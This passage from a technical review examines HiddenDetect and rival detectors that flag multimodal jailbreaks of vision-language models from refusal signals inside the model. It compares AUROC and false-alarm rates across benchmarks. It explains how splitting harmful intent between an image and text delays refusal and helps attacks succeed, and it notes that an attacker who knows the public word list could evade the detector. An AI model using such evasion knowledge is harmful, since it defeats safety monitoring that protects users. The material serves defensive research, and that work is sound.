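Each question in these tests is about a particular object or region, so the tests measure whether a model names it correctly, not how often it adds absent objects to a caption. The module was also trained on 10,727 question-answer pairs from the driving dataset, while the original models were not. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning which objects and answers are typical of the dataset. On the satellite images, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 34.7 with ordinary fine-tuning, slightly above the 33.2 it scored with the module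 and hints.

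## Can refusal words in intermediate layers reveal a jailbreak attempt?

Refusal words in intermediate layers can reveal many jailbreak attempts before the model starts to answer, but a detector based on them misses some attacks and flags many harmless requests. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, built such a detector and reported an average AUROC of 0.922 for LLaVA. In later tests with other attacks, models and harmless inputs, the average ranged from 0.68 to 0.94. (This is a different group from the Jiang and colleagues behind ProjectAway.)

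A multimodal jailbreak uses an image together with text to get a vision-language model to give an answer that its safety training should prevent. HiddenDetect decodes the last position of the prompt, which can attend to the image and all of the text, and from which the model computes the first word of its answer. Visual tokens usually come before the request and so can't attend to it. The original rationale for the logit lens also applies better to the last position than to visual tokens, because training moves the hidden state at the last position towards the next word, which may well be "Sorry" if the model is about to refuse.

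### From refusal words to a score

To build the detector, Jiang and colleagues first collected the model's answers to harmful prompts with images and extracted the most frequent refusal words. They then applied the logit lens to the last position at every layer and added any new refusal words among the top five vocabulary entries. They repeated this until hardly any new words appeared. The published list has 20 entries, including "sorry", "unfortunately", "illegal" and "deadly".

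The refusal vector r has one coordinate for each vocabulary entry, with a 1 at the words on the list and a 0 everywhere else. For a new prompt, the detector takes the last position's logits zₗ under the logit lens at each layer l and compares them with r:

Fₗ = (zₗ · r) / (‖zₗ‖ ‖r‖).

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "sorry", "illegal", "cake" and "the", and the first two are on the list, so r = (1, 1, 0, 0). If the logits are (2, 1, 2, 0), their dot product with r is 3. The logit vector has length 3 and r has length 1.41, so F = 3 / (3 × 1.41) = 0.71.

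Adding the same number to every logit changes this cosine but not the model's word probabilities. For example, subtracting 2 from all four logits lowers F to −0.32. Some differences in the score may therefore be unrelated to how likely a refusal word is.

The next step is to choose the layers. Jiang and colleagues ran six unsafe and six safe prompts through the model and subtracted the average F of the safe ones from that of the unsafe ones at each layer. They kept the range from the first to the last layer where this gap was larger than at the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, that was layers 16 to 29. Finally, the detector adds up F over the chosen layers with the trapezoidal rule, which approximates the area under the curve:

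score = Σ (Fₗ + Fₗ₊₁) / 2.

Here is an invented model with three layers.

| Layer | Average F, unsafe examples | Average F, safe examples | Gap | F for a new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Layers 1 and 2 have a larger gap than the final layer, so the detector keeps those two. The new prompt scores (0.28 + 0.60)/2 = 0.44. The average values give 0.50 for the unsafe examples and 0.20 for the safe ones. With a threshold of 0.35, the detector flags the prompt.

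Jiang and colleagues describe the method as training-free, but it needs the twelve labelled prompts and a threshold. Some of the six unsafe prompts also appear to have the same format as attacks in the test sets, which may have helped the detector.

### A later and weaker signal

Jiang and colleagues used the same readout to study why jailbreaks succeed. Direct harmful requests produced a strong refusal signal across the layers, with or without a matching image. For jailbreak prompts, the signal was weaker and peaked later. The peak came later still when the harmful intent was split between an image and text. Attacks succeeded more often when the signal peaked later.

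The researchers suggest that the model first has to combine the image and the text into one request, which delays the refusal signal. Direct requests with a matching image still produced a strong signal, so an image alone doesn't seem to be enough to weaken it, and the indirect form of the request must matter too.

The paper reports a strong correlation between a late peak and a successful attack, but gives no coefficient. The delay also may not cause the attack to succeed, since harmful intent that is hard to recognise could both delay the signal and make a refusal less likely.

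*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides some causal evidence that adding an image can suppress refusals by shifting the model's hidden state. The experiment removed the direction of this shift from the hidden state at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. On 63 jailbreak prompts with images, the refusal rate rose from 15.9% (10 prompts) to 61.9% (39 prompts). Removing a random direction, with a change of the same size, left the rate at 15.9%. But the image-shift direction is not the refusal vector, and the experiment didn't test whether an earlier refusal signal would have stopped the attacks.

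### The first results

Jiang and colleagues tested the detector on two sets of text prompts, XSTest and FigTxt, and two sets that combine images and text, MM-SafetyBench and FigImg. The table shows AUROC. GradSafe, the best of the other methods in their main comparison, detects unsafe prompts from the model's gradients.

| Model | XSTest | FigTxt | MM-SafetyBench | FigImg | Average | GradSafe, average |
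|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.922 | 0.798 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 | 0.903 | 0.776 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 | 0.826 | 0.721 |

The detector could have achieved its near-perfect results on MM-SafetyBench without recognising harm. The harmless inputs in that test come from MM-Vet, a benchmark of general abilities such as recognising objects and reading text, so they differ from the attacks in topic and format as well as intent. XSTest is a better check because its 250 harmless prompts are meant to expose models that refuse too readily. The detector scored lower on XSTest than on MM-SafetyBench for all three models.

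The choice of layers matters most for FigImg. In a separate test on LLaVA, the AUROC was 0.830 with the selected layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502, about chance, with only the unselected layers.

### A refusal or a dangerous topic?

Many of the 20 words on the list don't express a refusal. "Criminal", "deadly", "illegal" and "conspiracy" describe dangerous topics and are unlikely to begin an answer. A high score may mean only that the model has detected such a topic, whether or not it is about to refuse.

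*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. If so, the mixed list may help detection, because an attack could suppress "sorry" and leave "illegal" readable. The list could also make harmless questions about crime look suspicious. Scoring refusal words and harm words separately would show which the detector relies on, but Jiang and colleagues don't report such a test.

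The detector also depends on the model having learned to refuse. Without that training, there may be no refusal signal, and only the topic words could still help. A model that refuses in different words or another language would need a new word list. Even in a model that refuses, the method can only catch attacks that leave some trace of refusal or danger at the last position. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks may not produce the expected pattern.

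One remark in the paper seems to contradict its method. Jiang and colleagues plotted LLaVA's readouts for FigStep attacks, the source of FigImg, alongside those for harmless queries from MM-Vet. They report that the attacks move towards the refusal direction by layer 10 and that the two groups separate most clearly at layers 22 to 24, but then write that the harmless queries have the stronger refusal projections in those layers. If that were generally true across the selected range, the detector would rank most harmless queries above the attacks, and its AUROC would be below 0.5. It was 0.846 on FigImg, so they probably wrote "benign" where they meant "toxic". They also observe that many attacks score below harmless queries at the final layer, which is easier to reconcile with the results and is a reason to leave that layer out.

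To test whether the selected layers influence refusals, the researchers multiplied the weights of layers 16 to 29 by 1.1 and then by 1.2. They gave LLaVA harmless queries that contained dangerous-sounding words, each paired with a harmless image. The number of refusals rose from 33 to 47 at 1.1 and 49 at 1.2. These layers evidently affect refusals, but scaling their weights changes everything they compute, not just the component along the refusal vector. The researchers also didn't scale layers outside this range for comparison.

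*Compositional Unalignment* also cites several studies in which directions found by probes had no causal effect, including on refusals. A reliable correlation is enough to flag a jailbreak attempt, but HiddenDetect's accuracy can't show how the model decides to refuse.

### Other attacks and other harmless inputs

The main re-tests of HiddenDetect come from papers on later detectors. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also reads the last position of the prompt, but replaces the word list with a linear classifier for each layer that estimates the probability that an input is unsafe. The classifiers are trained on only 100 pairs of safe and openly harmful prompts, with no jailbreaks.

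The result is a profile s with one probability for each layer where the classifier is at least 90% accurate. A small network, trained only on safe inputs, compresses this profile and tries to reconstruct it as ŝ. The detector, called Learning to Detect, uses the squared error as its score:

score = ‖s − ŝ‖².

A jailbreak should produce an unusual profile that the network reconstructs badly. The table shows the average AUROC over five attacks, first with harmless questions from SEED-Bench and then with those from MM-Vet2.

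| Model | Harmless inputs | HiddenDetect | GradSafe | Learning to Detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | SEED-Bench | 0.867 | 0.730 | 1.000 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | MM-Vet2 | 0.807 | 0.608 | 0.980 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SEED-Bench | 0.676 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MM-Vet2 | 0.816 | 0.940 | 0.982 |
| CogVLM | SEED-Bench | 0.941 | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| CogVLM | MM-Vet2 | 0.820 | 0.637 | 0.968 |

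HiddenDetect still beats GradSafe on LLaVA and CogVLM but falls well behind it on Qwen2.5-VL. Both rows for each model use the same attacks, but changing the harmless inputs raised HiddenDetect's average by 0.14 on Qwen2.5-VL and lowered it by 0.12 on CogVLM. An AUROC for jailbreak detection therefore means little unless the reader knows which harmless inputs were used.

The averages also combine very different scores for individual attacks. With SEED-Bench as the harmless set, HiddenDetect scored 0.998 on the HADES attack against LLaVA but only 0.453 on the MML attack. On Qwen2.5-VL, it scored 0.337 on MML, so most of these attacks looked safer than ordinary questions.

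Some of HiddenDetect's weakness on Qwen2.5-VL may come from the settings, since Liang and colleagues used only layer 24 for this model, compared with fourteen layers for LLaVA. But when they fed HiddenDetect's features into their own detector in place of the probabilities from its trained probes, the AUROC dropped from nearly 1 to between 0.63 and 0.81, depending on the model. The trained probes therefore seem to capture safety information that a fixed list of words misses, although the rest of the detector was designed for the probes.

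### Few false alarms or many detections

A detector that monitors ordinary traffic has to keep false alarms rare, and AUROC is a poor measure of whether it does. In another version of the same work, *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) added a sixth attack and set each detector's threshold to flag only 1% of the harmless MM-Vet2 inputs. At these thresholds, HiddenDetect caught 26.5% of the attacks on LLaVA, 13.5% on Qwen2.5-VL and 12.4% on CogVLM, while Learning to Detect caught 48.7%, 76.4% and 71.7%, respectively.

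Even the stronger detector caught none of the MML attacks at this threshold, although its AUROC for them on LLaVA was 0.965. These results could both occur if 3.5% of harmless inputs scored higher than every attack and the rest scored lower than every attack. The AUROC would then be 0.965, but a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would be higher than every attack's score.

Individual results can also change with the sample. When Liang and colleagues repeated the test with all the attack inputs they could obtain or generate, HiddenDetect's AUROC for MML on LLaVA rose from 0.327 to 0.579. Its average AUROC over the six attacks rose from 0.823 to 0.868 on LLaVA and barely changed on the other two models.

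### Harmless requests that look suspicious

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) used a more varied set of harmless inputs. It combines the XSTest and FigTxt prompts with photographs and questions from people with visual impairments. The same paper introduces detectors that learn from both safe and harmful examples. One of them passes the last position's hidden state from a middle layer through a small trained network, then compares two distances:

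score = distance to nearby safe examples − distance to nearby harmful examples.

The score is high when an input lies closer to the harmful examples. Unlike Learning to Detect, this detector trains on some jailbreaks, but the test includes a type of attack left out of the training data. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | HiddenDetect, AUROC | HiddenDetect, false alarms | Trained detector, AUROC | Trained detector, false alarms |
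|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 90.1 | 16.8 | 97.7 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.9 | 37.3 | 96.3 | 17.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 75.9 | 57.1 | 92.6 | 15.5 |

HiddenDetect caught 68.7% of the attacks on InternVL3 but also flagged more than half of the harmless inputs. Its AUROC was 75.9%, so a better threshold must exist, and part of this failure comes from the difficulty of setting one in advance.

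The result for LLaVA is the best of the three, but most alarms would still be false if attacks were rare. If 10 of 1,000 requests were attacks, HiddenDetect would catch about 8 of them (a 79.9% detection rate) and flag about 166 harmless requests (a 16.8% false-alarm rate), so fewer than 1 in 20 flagged requests would be attacks. The trained detector, which catches 94.1% of attacks on LLaVA, would flag about 100 harmless requests.

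The false-alarm rates combine all harmless inputs, so they don't show how many false alarms involve prompts that merely sound dangerous. Unfamiliar inputs can also cause errors. JailDAM, a detector that learns only from safe examples, had an AUROC of 0.913 in a simple test. When the test also included harmless medical images and text-only instructions that JailDAM had not seen in training, the AUROC fell to 0.706 and only 57% of its alarms were correct.

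Learning to Detect could have the same weakness, since the network behind its score also learns only from safe inputs. Liang and colleagues checked this with university-level questions on art, computer science and mathematics. The average scores were close to those of ordinary safe inputs and well below those of attacks. However, these questions are unusual but don't sound dangerous, and the check didn't include HiddenDetect.

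The experiments with the trained detector support HiddenDetect's choice of position. On LLaVA, the detector's AUROC was 97.7% with the hidden state at the last position, 90.8% with an average over the last five positions, and 72.7% with an average over the whole input. Information about safety seems much easier to read just before the answer than across the whole prompt.

The differences between papers in HiddenDetect's results are harder to explain. On FigStep attacks against LLaVA, it scored 0.846 in the original test but only 0.577 in a preliminary comparison in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection*. The two tests took their harmless inputs from different versions of the same benchmark, MM-Vet, so those inputs are unlikely to account for the whole difference. All these comparisons come from developers of competing detectors, who have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's.

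The tests of HiddenDetect also don't include an attacker who knows about the detector. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this gap for their own method, which future attacks might evade by manipulating the hidden states. HiddenDetect may be especially vulnerable because its word list is public and anyone with the model's weights can compute the score.
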